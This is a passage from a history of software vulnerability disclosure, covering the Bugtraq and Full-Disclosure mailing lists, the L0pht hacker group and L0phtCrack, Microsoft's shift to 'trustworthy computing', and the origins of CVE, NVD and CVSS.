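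Marcus Ranum, chief technology officer of a security products firm, replied to arguments of this kind in *The Network Police Blotter* (2000). He wrote that usually only a few attackers know about a flaw before its discoverer publishes it, and that all the others learn about it from the publication. Rauch and Ranum could both be right, because they were worried about different attackers. A few skilled intruders who know of a secret flaw will use it on a valuable target, such as a bank or a weapons laboratory, while thousands of unskilled ones with a published exploit will attack whatever they can reach, including a small school that has nobody to install patches.

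Supporters also argued that administrators needed the details to defend themselves. Alan Rouse (2002), who had systems to protect, wanted anything that might warn him early, including exploit code and traces of real attacks, whoever sent it. Ranum answered that a tool can test for a flaw without breaking in, for instance by reporting that a program is out of date. He also pointed to a survey by Dan Farmer in which more than 60 per cent of internet sites ran web servers with already documented flaws. Most users did not read Bugtraq, he argued, and would only suffer from what appeared there. He suggested that publishers who wanted to help could give two or three weeks' warning before disclosing a serious hole, so that users could switch the software off.

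A test that checks for a flaw without breaking in would have suited Neuman and Hayes, but someone who understands the flaw has to write it. A vague advisory also does little to stop skilled attackers, though it does hinder unskilled ones and administrators who have no time to read source code. Pavel Kankovsky, whom David Dawes (1998) quotes, found some of the bugs behind a later xterm advisory in ten minutes by following CERT's clues through the source code.

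The case for public pressure depended on how vendors behaved without it. Levy recalled that in the list's early days vendors were not making patches, so subscribers worked out how to fix the software themselves. *A Note on Security Disclosures* (2000), an answer to critics in the same USENIX magazine, called the vendors' record with vulnerabilities notoriously bad. Ranum thought public humiliation insulted careful vendors and barely troubled careless ones. In his view, Microsoft had sometimes issued patches quickly but had left a badly flawed password system in Windows for years. He preferred to hold vendors accountable for knowingly selling dangerous software, as a car maker would be if its cars tended to catch fire. That might have worked better than shaming, but someone who found a flaw in 2000 could not change the law and could publish the flaw the same day. Economists later tried to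 measure whether publication speeds up fixes.

A finder accused of extortion is certainly making a threat when he says he will publish, but he is demanding a repair that the vendor's customers need. Ryan Russell of SecurityFocus (in a reply to the list, 2001) asked whether someone who publishes true information about a company should pay for the lawsuits that follow. His comparison works less well when the vendor never had a chance to act. Alun Jones, a software author quoted by Andrew Hintz (2004), joined Bugtraq because someone had posted an exploit for his program without telling him. Nobody had demanded anything of Jones, and his users were exposed while he found out.

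Both sides soon argued over Code Red, a worm that spread in the summer of 2001 through a flaw in Microsoft's web server. A security firm, eEye Digital Security, had announced the flaw in June. In *Can we afford full disclosure of security holes?*, Richard Smith (2001) called a $2 billion estimate of the clean-up cost "total hype". But even a hundredth of that was $20 million, and he did not think eEye had needed to release the full details. Chris Wolfe (2001) answered that Microsoft's own advisory and a decent debugging tool were enough to build the attack. Russell (2002) later pointed out that eEye had never released exploit code for this flaw, and that the worm's author had needed no help. Starting with this flaw, eEye stopped publishing exploits.

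Tim Toole, a network security administrator at Sandia National Laboratories, had found an earlier worm that used an older Microsoft flaw. In PCWorld's *Motives of Code Red Bug Hunters Questioned*, he argued that its author had waited for somebody to announce a new flaw and then adapted the worm. If so, a short advisory would probably have served the author almost as well as a long one, which weakens Smith's complaint about the details. But this attacker would also have learned of the flaw only from the announcement, which counts against Rauch's argument. Levy defended publication that August in *Full Disclosure is a necessary evil* (2001), an essay whose title conceded some of the harm.

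### SecurityFocus, Symantec and the rival list

Levy was by then co-founder and chief technology officer of SecurityFocus, which had taken over Bugtraq in July 1999. The company ran a news site and a vulnerability database, and sold early warnings to businesses through its DeepSight service. The list did not at first become more cautious under company ownership. In December 2000 the security consultancy @stake submitted a short notice about a hole in AOL's instant messenger. Thomas Greene (2000) reported that Levy rejected it because it gave too little detail. Microsoft had also begun posting summaries that sent readers to its own website for the rest. Levy feared that if others did the same, the information would end up elsewhere and the list would lose its value.

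In October 2001 he handed the list to a colleague, David Ahmad, so he could work on a company product, and told subscribers that he would still "exert my influence when appropriate". Within weeks he attacked a plan by several companies to limit what they disclosed, calling it an "information cartel" in an interview with SecurityFocus.

Some subscribers were already unhappy with Bugtraq, and on 9 July 2002 Len Rose created a rival list named Full-Disclosure. Its announcement, *New security mailing list.. full-disclosure* (2002), said that Bugtraq under Chasin had stood for immediate and full publication but had since changed for the worse, and that the new list would be unmoderated. The list began about a week before news came out that SecurityFocus was being sold to Symantec, a large maker of security software, although people have since described it as a protest against that sale. Symantec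 completed the purchase on 6 August.

Full-Disclosure showed how easily contributors could leave Bugtraq, and what they gave up by leaving. An anonymous member posted CERT/CC's embargoed reports there in 2003. John Cartwright, who ran the list after Rose, closed it in March 2014 when a security researcher demanded that he delete a large amount of material and threatened legal action. Cartwright had always expected such a demand to come from a vendor. Fyodor, who wrote a well-known network scanner, restarted the list within days. According to its website, the list now supports researchers' right to decide how to publish their own discoveries.

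Contributors to Bugtraq had never controlled it. Chasin could remove 43 people on his own authority and pass the list to anyone he liked. But Chasin, and Levy in his early years, had little to gain from reading a message before everyone else, whereas Symantec's DeepSight customers paid for early knowledge. After the purchase, some researchers noticed that nobody approved posts at weekends and that information from some of the delayed posts was appearing in DeepSight. Bugtraq had had delays before, and these may have been due only to office hours. Whatever the cause, researchers who gave their findings away were now supplying a company that could sell them before passing them on. CERT/CC's unpaid finders had made much the same complaint about its paying members. After a conference debate on the trade in flaws, the lawyer Jennifer Granick concluded that commercialisation meant more private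 control and that this was bad for security.

In 2003 Ahmad proposed giving subscribers a say in the future of the list and the website. People sent in their views, but nothing changed as a result. In exchange for its independence, Bugtraq got paid moderators and machines that did not depend on a friend at an internet provider. It ran this way for about twenty years, far longer than it had as a volunteer project.

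The arrangement lasted until the list's owners lost interest. Symantec stopped updating the public vulnerability database in July 2019 and stopped approving Bugtraq posts in February 2020, without telling subscribers why. Two months later the consultancy Accenture acquired SecurityFocus as part of a larger deal. In January 2021 Accenture announced that Bugtraq would close at the end of the month, as The Cyber Post reported in *Iconic BugTraq security mailing list shuts down after 27 years* (2021). Subscribers objected, and Accenture reversed the decision within days. The message announcing that the list would continue was the last one posted for more than five years.

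In August 2026 Jonathan Brossard, a security researcher, bought SecurityFocus and the Bugtraq name. He restarted the list and added a second list for AI security research and formal proofs. The press release, *Bugtraq Is Back* (2026), reports more than 120,000 references to Bugtraq and its website in the public catalogues of vulnerabilities. Those references still pointed to Bugtraq after the contributors moved to Full-Disclosure. The old messages survived partly because a volunteer known as Solar Designer had kept a copy of the archive. Brossard is now looking for volunteers to moderate new messages.

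## The L0pht, hackers who became consultants

The L0pht (pronounced "loft"), a group that published on Bugtraq, began in Boston in about 1992 because two couples had run out of room. Brian Hassick and John Lester, known online as Brian Oblivion and Count Zero, had filled their homes with second-hand computers, and their wives were making hats there too. Members recalled in *We Got to Be Cool About This* (Fisher, 2018) that the couples rented a loft around the corner, with hats on one side and computers on the other. When the hat business closed, they asked other hackers from the local bulletin boards to help with the rent.

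A desk cost $100 a month, or half that if two people shared it, according to *A disaster foretold*, a Washington Post history of the group (Timberg, 2015). Most members paid out of their wages. Chris Wysopal ("Weld Pond") was a programmer at Lotus, Cris Thomas ("Space Rogue") worked in a computer shop, and Peiter Zatko ("Mudge") was at BBN, a contractor that had helped build the early internet. Joe Grand ("Kingpin"), the youngest, was still at school, and his parents paid his share. Members used handles because they feared their employers would fire them, and because a vendor would find it harder to sue someone it could not name. None of them relied on Microsoft for money, so they could criticise it freely as long as their employers did not find out.

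Some members wanted to turn the club into a serious security project that paid for itself. Lester, who had thought of the name, preferred "a very loose hacker collective". He told Fisher (2018, *Microsoft Was Freaking Out*) that he and the group parted when it moved to a bigger space in nearby Watertown.

In the early years, members' reports to Microsoft's security address seemed to disappear. Officials at software companies who did reply often asked whether anybody else knew about the flaw. The group got faster answers by posting advisories on its own website. Journalists read them and called the vendor, but intruders read them too. Grand defended the practice with Rauch's argument that other people probably already knew about the flaw.

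### The argument over Windows passwords

In March 1997 Jeremy Allison, a free-software developer, released pwdump, a program that copied the password records from Windows NT. Microsoft was selling NT to businesses as a more secure alternative to Unix. NT stored hashes instead of the passwords themselves. A hash is the result of a scrambling calculation that is hard to reverse, but someone who has one can still guess a password, scramble the guess and check whether the results match. Allison presented pwdump as a way to move users from NT to Unix, but told the trade newspaper EE Times that it was "a double-edged sword", according to CMP Media, the newspaper's publisher.

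The L0pht had a guessing program working the same day, and released it in April as L0phtCrack. In the Bugtraq announcement, *L0pht Advisory*, mudge and weld (1997) explained why the guessing was so easy. NT kept two hashes of each password, one in an older format called LANMAN. To make the LANMAN hash, it capitalized every letter, padded or cut the password to 14 characters, split it into halves of seven and scrambled each half separately.

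The split removed most of the protection that a long password should give. If passwords use only capital letters, digits, spaces, hyphens and underscores, there are 39 possible characters and 39¹⁴ possible passwords of 14 characters, or about 19 billion trillion. But an attacker who can test the halves separately has to try only 39⁷ combinations, about 137 billion, because each guess can be compared with both halves at once. This took the L0pht a little over three days on an ordinary desktop computer. Trying whole passwords at the same speed would have taken about a billion years. L0phtCrack then used the newer hash to work out which letters were really capitals, which needed at most 16,384 further guesses for a password of 14 letters. Passwords of seven characters or fewer were even weaker, and an attacker could easily pick them out of the list because their empty second half always gave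 the same result.

Mike Nash, Microsoft's marketing director for the server version of NT, at first acknowledged to EE Times that pwdump showed a security flaw. The company then declared that the problem "is not a security flaw in WindowsNT", in a statement quoted by Goerzen and Coleman. It argued that pwdump worked only for someone who already had administrator privileges, and that such a person can compromise any system. Nash also told Lange (1997), in *Hackers keep the heat on Windows NT security*, that strong passwords would defeat password guessing.

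Nash was right that pwdump required an administrator's powers. But hashing is meant to protect passwords even after somebody has the file, and NT's older hashes did that badly. Philip Eskelin, an NT specialist at a recruiting firm, told Lange that intruders had other ways to gain those powers, such as a disguised program or a flaw in Microsoft's browser. Strong passwords did not help much either, if a desktop computer could try every combination. Zatko exaggerated slightly when he gave "s753@6yz" as an example of a password that was no longer safe, because the three-day run had not included the @ sign. A somewhat longer run would have found the password.

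Microsoft also had a practical reason to keep the old format, since older software still used it. Swoyer (1997) reported in *Backward Compatibility Keeps NT 5.0 Vulnerable* that hackers and analysts expected this compatibility to weaken even the next version of NT.

With L0phtCrack, administrators no longer had to choose between Nash's word and Zatko's, because they could run the program on their own network and watch the passwords appear. Wysopal had given it a graphical display, and it became the usual way to demonstrate password cracking. On one network the group found 700 users with the password "CHANGEME". The first version was free. The group later charged $50, then raised the price to $500 after learning what security consultants earned. One customer was the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies. Intruders could also use the program, and nobody knows how many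 did.

Microsoft changed the product that year. Its *Where NT Stores Passwords* describes an optional "system key" that encrypted the whole password store. This made the hashes harder to steal but left the old way of making them in place.

### A dinner in Las Vegas and Back Orifice

In July 1997 Microsoft employees had dinner in Las Vegas with three of the company's loudest critics: Zatko, Yobie Benjamin and Al Walker, known as Hobbit. They met between the Black Hat and DEF CON hacker conferences. At Black Hat, Microsoft's director of NT architecture had twice interrupted Walker's talk to dispute it. Benjamin thought the dinner "a good first effort". Zatko said he nearly walked out after seven minutes because the Microsoft staff were "so not getting it". A Microsoft marketing director told EE Times that hackers "do a service". Within weeks, though, the L0pht sent a new version of L0phtCrack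 to Bugtraq, along with a long list of insults.

A browser flaw led to a more useful arrangement. Christien Rioux ("Dildog"), an MIT student who later joined the L0pht, found that a link could make Internet Explorer 4 run an attacker's instructions, through the same kind of mistake that Ines found in Postrider. He published the exploit in his advisory. Microsoft eventually wrote to the L0pht and offered to fix flaws if the hackers reported them before publishing. CERT/CC had been passing reports to vendors privately for years, so although Wysopal remembers this as the first coordinated disclosure, it was at most the first between the L0pht and Microsoft.

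The Cult of the Dead Cow, another hacker group, had less interest in such arrangements. In 1998 it released Back Orifice, a program for controlling a Windows computer remotely, with or without the owner's consent. The name made fun of Microsoft's BackOffice software. Goerzen and Coleman record that when Microsoft condemned the program, a member replied that the group would "let the public determine which one of us looks better in black". Rioux, who belonged to both groups, then wrote Back Orifice 2000, which also worked on Windows NT.

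Back Orifice is harder to justify than L0phtCrack. An administrator could use L0phtCrack to find weak passwords and replace them, but Back Orifice didn't show home computer owners anything they could fix. It mainly attracted media coverage. Gabriella Coleman called this approach "security by spectacle" in a talk for the Berkman Klein Center (*Security by Spectacle*, 2021). The campaign reached people who would never read Bugtraq, but it also gave unskilled intruders a convenient tool.

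### Seven hackers before the Senate

By 1998 national newspapers were writing about the L0pht, and the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs invited it to testify. Wysopal had heard that the invitation was the idea of Richard Clarke, a White House counter-terrorism official, but told Decipher's *Thirty Minutes or Less* (2018) that he had never been sure. Zatko insisted that the members be allowed to use their handles. Committee staff said that only people in witness protection had testified under assumed names before. Thomas later suspected that the FBI had checked who they were anyway.

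On 19 May 1998, seven hackers testified before the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs under the names Mudge, Weld Pond, Brian Oblivion, Kingpin, Space Rogue, John Tan and Stefan von Neumann. The transcript is in the committee's *Weak Computer Security in Government* (1998). Fred Thompson, the chairman, asked whether the seven of them could make the internet unusable for the whole country within 30 minutes. Mudge said that one of them could do it with a few packets of data, by cutting the large network providers off from each other, and that others would need days to work out what was happening.

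The attack exploited a flaw in BGP, the system networks use to share routes for traffic. Thomas said twenty years later that vendors had patched the flaw before the hearing. Zatko told the senators that providers stayed exposed because checking the traffic would slow it slightly and lose them business. Both could be true if equipment vendors had issued a patch that providers had not installed. Still, vendors had at least partly dealt with the flaw behind the claim that made the L0pht famous.

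The hackers spent more of their time on who should pay for insecure software. Thomas said that Volkswagen had found a fault in three cars and written to 8,500 owners, whereas a software company that knew of three break-ins would write to nobody. Wysopal mentioned a bicycle lock maker that paid up to $1,000 if a thief defeated one of its locks. Zatko asked the senators to hold companies liable when their products failed and to lift the limits on exporting encryption. He also said that CERT/CC did more harm than good by keeping flaws secret.

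The senators were delighted with the witnesses. John Glenn called them "the white hats", and Joseph Lieberman compared them to Rachel Carson, who had warned the public about pesticides. Thompson said, "We are going to have to do something about it." The committee released three GAO reports on federal computer security that day, and held two more hearings that year and another in 2000. The National Security Archive's *Cybersecurity* (2019) lists them, and notes that Congress had held narrower hearings on computer security before. The liability proposal made no progress. Thompson told Timberg in 2015 that the problem was very difficult and that there was "no immediate political payoff for anyone".

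The members gained more from the hearing than the public did. Magazine articles soon revealed some of their real names, but their employers did not fire them after all. They began to plan a company.

### The sale to @stake

One possible buyer, Cambridge Technology Partners, let the L0pht test its security during the negotiations. Grand broke into the voicemail of the executive handling the deal, and the group heard him discuss how much he would pay and wonder whether he needed Grand and Hassick, who worked on hardware. When the hackers presented their findings, the company's managers realised what had happened and never spoke to them again, according to Decipher's *Nothing's Going to Last Forever* (2018).

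In January 2000 the group merged instead with @stake, a new security consultancy with $10 million from investors. Zatko had argued that without a deal they would remain "the greatest garage band in the world", known only on their own block. Wysopal told Timberg that other hackers thought the group was "selling out to the Man, which of course we were". The members could now quit their day jobs to do security work full time, but they no longer controlled the organisation they worked for.

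The investors brought in a chief executive and did not want the word "hacker" associated with the company. Thomas's popular daily news site, the Hacker News Network, became the Security News Network. Thomas went to the marketing department, and the company soon fired him. After the technology market collapsed, the chief executive told Wysopal to choose another member of the old group to dismiss, and Wysopal chose Hassick, one of its founders. Zatko became seriously ill with anxiety. @stake's largest clients included Microsoft, which required it to sign non-disclosure agreements about what it found. Symantec, which already owned Bugtraq, bought @stake in 2004.

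### What made Microsoft change

In January 2002 Bill Gates told Microsoft's staff in a memo that security, under the name "trustworthy computing", was now "the highest priority for all the work we are doing". The company took thousands of engineers off new products to change how it designed and wrote software. It also hired hackers, a policy that a member of the L0pht described to Goerzen and Coleman as "If you can't beat them, hire them". Window Snyder, who had worked at @stake, started a conference called BlueHat where outside hackers could speak to Microsoft's staff.

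Goerzen and Coleman give the hackers' campaign much of the credit, but the dates make it hard to credit the campaign alone. L0phtCrack came out almost five years before the memo, and Back Orifice more than three. In that time Microsoft patched particular flaws and learned to talk to the people who found them, but it did not change how it built software. The worms came much closer to the memo. ILOVEYOU spread through Microsoft's email program in May 2000 and reached an estimated tenth of the world's computers, and Code Red and Nimda followed in 2001. Timberg writes that major customers then told Gates to improve or lose their business. In a December 1999 question to the L0pht, reprinted by Webster (1999) in *Slashdot*, a reader had predicted that the public would learn about security only when a worm brought down the Windows part of the internet.

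The attacks of 11 September 2001 probably mattered less to Microsoft. Goerzen and Coleman say the attacks helped the security industry grow, and that hackers who had already made themselves respectable were well placed to benefit. This helps explain why governments and companies were hiring, but not why Microsoft rebuilt its development process.

The worms and the campaign were partly connected, however. Code Red used the flaw that eEye had announced, so publication contributed to both the damage and the criticism. By the time customers complained, they had also learned from the campaign to blame the vendor, whereas in 1997 Microsoft could still say that administrators should guard their accounts better. Most likely, worms and customers forced the change in 2002, but the hackers had influenced what customers demanded and whom Microsoft could hire to deliver it.

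The results were slow to appear. Timberg writes that the first big improvement came with Windows Vista in 2006, and older versions of Windows remained in use for years after that.

### The dismissal of Dan Geer

On 24 September 2003 seven security specialists published *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), a report for a computer industry association. It argued that Microsoft's dominance was itself a danger to security, because nearly everyone ran the same software and one flaw could expose them all. Its first listed author was Dan Geer, chief technology officer of @stake. Geer and the L0pht's members had each hesitated to join the firm until they heard that the other might.

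The next day @stake announced that Geer no longer worked there. According to Computerworld's *Anti-Microsoft security report mired in politics*, the firm backdated his dismissal to 23 September, the day before the report appeared, and got a "hefty percentage" of its income from Microsoft. The firm said that it had not approved Geer's part in the report and did not share the report's views. An unnamed official told Computerworld that the content was not the issue. The official said that Geer, as a corporate officer, should have known that Microsoft was a client, and that it was "a matter of ethics and respect for clients" (reposted on Full Disclosure, 2003).

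Microsoft denied any part in the decision, and no evidence has appeared that it asked for it. It did not need to ask, because a consultancy that depends on a few large clients can work out what will annoy them. @stake had promised more openness than an accountancy firm, where the official's argument would be reasonable because officers do not usually attack clients in public. Kobly (2003), in *@Stake pulls pin on Geer*, reminded Bugtraq's readers that the firm's website spoke of taking things apart and sharing what it learned "with the world".

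### The anti-security attacks and the charge of selling out

Hackers in the anti-security movement already saw people like the L0pht as the enemy. They wanted exploits to stay with the small underground crews that had long traded them. Coleman and Goerzen's *Anti-security* describes these crews as secret societies that bartered discoveries. A published exploit loses most of its value in such a trade, because vendors patch the flaw and everyone else has the code. The professionals were therefore making money from work that made the crews' exploits less valuable.

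As the security business kept growing, some in the movement launched "pr0j4kt m4yh3m", a campaign named after the one in the film *Fight Club*, to break into the computers of white hats. Goerzen and Coleman say the attacks were so successful that professionals came to see being hacked as a rite of passage, but they do not give a count or name the victims, so the scale is uncertain. The attacks embarrassed people who sold security but did not slow the industry. Around 2010, an offshoot of the activist group Anonymous took the name AntiSec. It stole documents to expose how companies and governments used surveillance, whereas the earlier movement had wanted to keep exploits scarce.

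Goerzen and Coleman make a milder version of the same accusation, writing that as many of these hackers entered industry in the 2000s, "they lost their oppositional edge". @stake's history supports this. The L0pht had ridiculed Microsoft in public, but @stake signed agreements not to discuss what it found at Microsoft. Grand told Timberg that the group had needed "to be able to speak the truth about everybody", and that this did not last long.

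The Geer affair suggests a narrower conclusion, that what a professional could say depended on who the employer's clients were and how easily the employer could dismiss the speaker. Geer remained outspoken while working in industry, and he lost his job for it. His co-authors included Bruce Schneier, who had founded his own security company, and Computerworld reported only one dismissal. Wysopal, who founded the security company Veracode with Rioux in 2006, still told Timberg in 2015 that the market would not make the internet secure on its own. The same two factors apply to AI safety researchers who join the laboratories they used to criticise.

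Industry also hired people the underground had not always welcomed. Katie Moussouris joined The Works at 15 and kept going to its gatherings even though some regulars were unfriendly. She later worked at @stake, and Goerzen and Coleman name her and Snyder among those who brought hackers' methods into companies and government. Moussouris told Decipher that she understood the grief over the lost "purity" of hacking, but pointed to the careers that had since opened up, first in testing companies' defences and then in bug bounties, which pay outsiders for the flaws they report.

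## CVE, one list of names for software flaws

In 1998 Steve Christey, a network security auditor at the nonprofit MITRE, was choosing a scanner, a program that tests computers for known vulnerabilities. One company said its product checked for 400 and another said 200, but the two products turned out to cover about the same number of separate flaws. Each company counted in its own way, and Christey could not tell whether two tools were testing for the same flaws, according to Route Fifty's *CVE*, an article for the tenth anniversary of the list he went on to edit.

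Each company also made up its own names. In 2002 Martin, Christey and Baker, in *A Progress Report on the CVE Initiative*, set out what twelve organisations had called a single vulnerability in 1998. It was in phf, a phone-book program supplied as an example with web servers. Anyone on the internet could add certain punctuation marks to a phf query, and the server would run whatever command followed them. These are seven of the twelve names:

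| Organisation | Name for the phf flaw |
|---|---|
| CERT/CC | CA-96.06.cgi_example_code |
| IBM's emergency response service | ERS-SVA-E01-1996:002.1 |
| CERIAS, a research centre at Purdue University | http_escshellcmd |
| Symantec | #180 HTTP server CGI example code compromises http server |
| DARPA | 0x00000025 = HTTP PHF attack |
| SecurityFocus | #629 phf Remote Command Execution Vulnerability |
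| Bugtraq | PHF Attacks – fun and games for the whole family |

A search of all twelve for "phf" would have missed four, including CERT/CC's advisory. Route Fifty's *Mitre publishes a dictionary of security threats* (2000) pointed out that administrators could not apply a fix if they were unsure which problem a tool had reported.

The databases also divided flaws up differently, so better names alone would not have solved the problem. Mann and Christey (1999), in *Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities*, looked up NFS, a system for sharing files between Unix machines. One database had 4 entries for it and another had 20, so it was unclear how many flaws NFS had. A scanner ran 13 separate checks, all referring to the same six CERT/CC advisories.

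### A proposal that left almost everything out

David Mann and Christey proposed a common list of vulnerabilities at a workshop at Purdue in January 1999. Translating directly between databases requires a table for every pair, or *n*(*n* − 1)/2 tables for *n* databases, so twelve databases need 66. Matching each database to a common list takes only twelve tables, and a thirteenth database adds one more. The method loses some precision, because two databases may both draw a fine distinction that the common list ignores. Mann and Christey accepted that loss because nobody was maintaining the 66 tables.

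Mann and Christey proposed that each entry on the common list should have a unique name and a description just long enough to tell it from the others. It would have no severity score, list of affected systems or classification. MITRE had tried to record which operating systems each flaw affected, and had given up because the information was too hard to find. If one company could not settle that for its own use, rivals were unlikely to agree on anything as debatable as severity. Mann and Christey argued that every extra field would give people one more thing to disagree about. They compared their list to the names that Lavoisier and his colleagues gave 33 chemical elements in 1787, more than eighty years before Mendeleev arranged the elements in a table.

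They also had a commercial reason to leave details out of the list. Several companies sold information about vulnerabilities, and some of the most complete databases were under copyright. A free public list with severity ratings and repair instructions would have competed with them. Users later asked for both, but Martin and colleagues explain that MITRE refused, partly because of the extra work and partly to avoid that competition. The list did gain one more field in 1999, for references to published accounts of each flaw, because these helped readers check that they had the right one.

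Adam Shostack was in the audience at Purdue, wondering "who the heck MITRE was". His start-up made security tools and spent much effort working out which flaws its competitors' products looked for. In Shostack + Friends' *25 Years of CVE*, he recalls driving to MITRE's office in Burlington, Massachusetts, to lobby its managers to take the idea further. A small company had particular reason to want common names, because they would let it show customers how its product compared with a bigger rival's without paying someone to work out which flaws the rival's names referred to.

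MITRE was an acceptable host because it sold no security products. Internet Security Systems (ISS), which owned one of the copyrighted databases, and several of its competitors helped with the first draft of the list. When MITRE launched the list at a SANS conference in 1999, people from competing companies staffed the stand together. In the summer of 2000, ten organisations gave MITRE copies of their vulnerability databases.

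Baker, Christey and colleagues credited this progress mainly to the decision to leave so much out, in *The Development of a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities and Exposures* (1999). They were judging their own design, but the behaviour of the rival companies supports their view. Two other groups were then designing languages for security tools to exchange data, but neither had produced a list of flaws that the tools could refer to.

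Elias Levy, Bugtraq's moderator, had joined the CVE project but disliked its publicity. When MITRE announced an initiative to "boost cyber-defenses", he replied under the name Aleph One in *Boosting Cyber-Defense* (1999), "Man, what a load of crap." He wrote that the list was only a set of identifiers for matching up databases and tools, and did not even tell anyone how to fix a flaw. This was accurate, but his own company, SecurityFocus, sold what the list left out, so it would have found a more useful list harder to support.

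### The board and the first 321 entries

By late April 1999 MITRE had compiled a draft list of 663 vulnerabilities from scanners, a public database, a product for detecting attacks and a well-known hacker site that collected exploits. Baker and colleagues compared some of these sources with the draft and found that none covered even half of it. The better of two commercial tools covered 41 per cent, CERT/CC's advisories 14 per cent and the hacker site 7 per cent.

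An editorial board began checking the draft in May. The CVE Program's *History* puts its initial membership at 19, probably counting organisations, since the launch announcement named CERT/CC, IBM, Cisco and 16 others as MITRE's partners. Baker and colleagues listed 23 people, four of them from MITRE. Most of the rest worked for universities or companies that made security tools. Levy was also a member, as was Russ Cooper, who ran the mailing list for Microsoft's flaws. Neither Microsoft nor the hacker site was represented, although MITRE had used the site's exploits. New members joined by invitation.

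The board could not agree on what a vulnerability was. Many Unix machines ran a service called finger, which gave anyone who asked information about the machine's users. Some organisations saw no harm in this, but others considered it a serious breach of their security policy. The board called such conditions "exposures", meaning they were not vulnerabilities in themselves but could help an attacker. Mann and Christey's "Common Vulnerability Enumeration" therefore became Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, and kept the initials CVE. MITRE published the first 321 entries in September 1999.

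### One flaw or two

A new report started as a candidate. The phf flaw was CAN-1999-0067 until the board accepted it, and then became CVE-1999-0067, so people could use the number while the board was still deciding whether the flaw was real.

If somebody had posted Ines's Postrider flaw to Bugtraq in 2001, MITRE would probably have picked it up from one of the regular summaries that security companies sent in. A program would have compared the report with everything already on file, giving most weight to rare words such as "Postrider", and shown an analyst about ten close matches. If none described the same flaw, Christey, as editor, would have given the flaw a number and sent it to the board in a batch of 20 to 50.

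Members could vote to accept a candidate if the vendor had acknowledged the flaw, if they had reproduced it themselves, or if somebody they trusted had reported or reproduced it. They were still debating whether someone else's confirmation was enough. They could also ask for changes, reject the candidate or register no opinion. The board's votes guided Christey, but MITRE had final authority. He announced a provisional decision, allowed at least four working days for objections and then made the final decision.

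MITRE and the board needed written rules for deciding whether two reports described one flaw or two, and they revised those rules for about eighteen months. Suppose Ines finds that Postrider 4.2 mishandles both long subject lines and long sender names. These are the same kind of mistake in the same version of the same program, so they share one number, and the description mentions both. If version 4.0 had only the subject-line mistake, the two mistakes get separate numbers. They also get separate numbers if the second is a different kind of mistake, such as a badly protected file. When the same mistake appears in several programs, the programs share a number if they come only as a bundle. People can install Microsoft Word and PowerPoint separately, so the same mistake in both gets two numbers.

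These rules do not always match how a programmer would count mistakes in the code. Martin and colleagues admit that the rules were "not optimal" from an academic point of view, but say that analysts could apply them without source code or exploits, which vendors and finders often kept private. The resulting count was also less likely to change when more details came out. Because one CVE number can cover several mistakes, counting CVE numbers is an imprecise way to compare the security of two products.

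The ten databases that companies gave MITRE in 2000 contained about 8,400 records of older flaws. By the time of the progress report, MITRE had rejected 2,500 as duplicates or outside the list's scope. Another 3,900 were too vague to use without more information, and 1,100 needed longer study. The remaining 900 produced only 563 candidates. Much of what the companies had been selling was evidently repetition or guesswork, though some of the vague records may have described real flaws.

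The board could not keep up with new reports. In May 2002 the list had 2,032 accepted entries and 2,325 candidates still waiting. Some reports of flaws in obscure software seemed likely to wait for ever, because no board member knew the finder or could test the program. The vetting was supposed to keep out false reports, but it also favoured finders with a reputation and flaws in well-known products.

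### A label for compatible products

At a meeting in August 1999, board members discussed what to call products that used the common names. They rejected "CVE compliant" because it implied that somebody had checked the product, and preferred "CVE compatible", which promised only a good-faith effort to use the names and correct mistakes (Christey 1999, *CVE Review Meeting summary*). They also advised MITRE to trademark "CVE" before anyone else did.

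A company could declare on a short form that it intended to make its product compatible with CVE, and MITRE would put the declaration on its website without testing the product. Fifteen products were on their way to compatibility in October 1999, and 81 by May 2002. MITRE began internal trials of a formal evaluation only in February 2002, so for more than two years it relied on the companies' own statements. The declarations were easy to make, which probably helped the CVE names spread, but a customer could not be sure how carefully a company had matched its database to the list.

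Government buyers gave companies a stronger reason to take part. NIST recommended in 2002 that federal agencies use CVE names, and in June 2004 the Defense Information Systems Agency began requiring products that used them. Federal agencies also paid for the list, and executives from many of them sat on a separate council that advised MITRE on priorities and tried to secure long-term funding. The Department of Homeland Security became the sponsor after its creation in 2003.

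### The National Vulnerability Database and CVSS

In August 2005 NIST opened the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), funded by Homeland Security, to provide the information that CVE left out. Its creator, Peter Mell, wanted everyone in the United States to have information on all the vulnerabilities in their computers. NVD copied new entries from CVE every five minutes, according to eWeek's *NIST Database Tracks Software Weaknesses*, and let people search them by product, version and severity. NIST's *Comprehensive Database of Computer Vulnerabilities Now Available* (2005) announced that it had almost 12,000 entries at launch.

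Mell could build NVD quickly because MITRE had already named the flaws, but NVD also missed whatever MITRE had missed. Brian Martin of OSVDB, a volunteer-run database, made this objection in *NIST, DHS add national vulnerability database to mix* (Lemos, 2005). Mell agreed that the world needed several databases, partly because "you never know if funding will get cutoff".

NVD adopted the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to rate severity. Companies including Cisco, eBay, ISS and Qualys had designed it for a council that advised the US government on infrastructure, and the council introduced it in 2004. FIRST, the forum of response teams, took charge of it the next year. CVSS produces a number from 0 to 10. The base score depends on how an attacker reaches the flaw, how difficult the attack is, whether it needs a login, and how much harm it does to the secrecy, accuracy and availability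 of data. Two optional adjustments allow for changing circumstances, such as the release of a patch, and for how much a particular organisation depends on the affected machine.

Ines's flaw would rate as severe on every measure, because an attacker can send Postrider a message from anywhere, without a password, and make the server run any command. If Postrider runs with an administrator's powers, the first version of CVSS gives the flaw a score of 10. If the attack worked only in special circumstances, the formula would multiply that score by 0.8, giving 8. But if Postrider runs as an ordinary user, the attacker gets only partial control, and the score is 7. Two competent analysts could therefore score the same flaw differently if they made different assumptions about how customers set up the program.

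This happened often. Reid, Mell and Scarfone (2007) acknowledge in *CVSS-SIG Version 2 History* that the first version had not been widely reviewed. A group at FIRST scored the same flaws separately and compared the results. Its members disagreed about what privileges web servers usually have, and about whether to count harm to a website's visitors or only to the site. A second version in June 2007 set rules for both. NIST's statisticians also helped revise the formula, because the old one had bunched scores around a few values.

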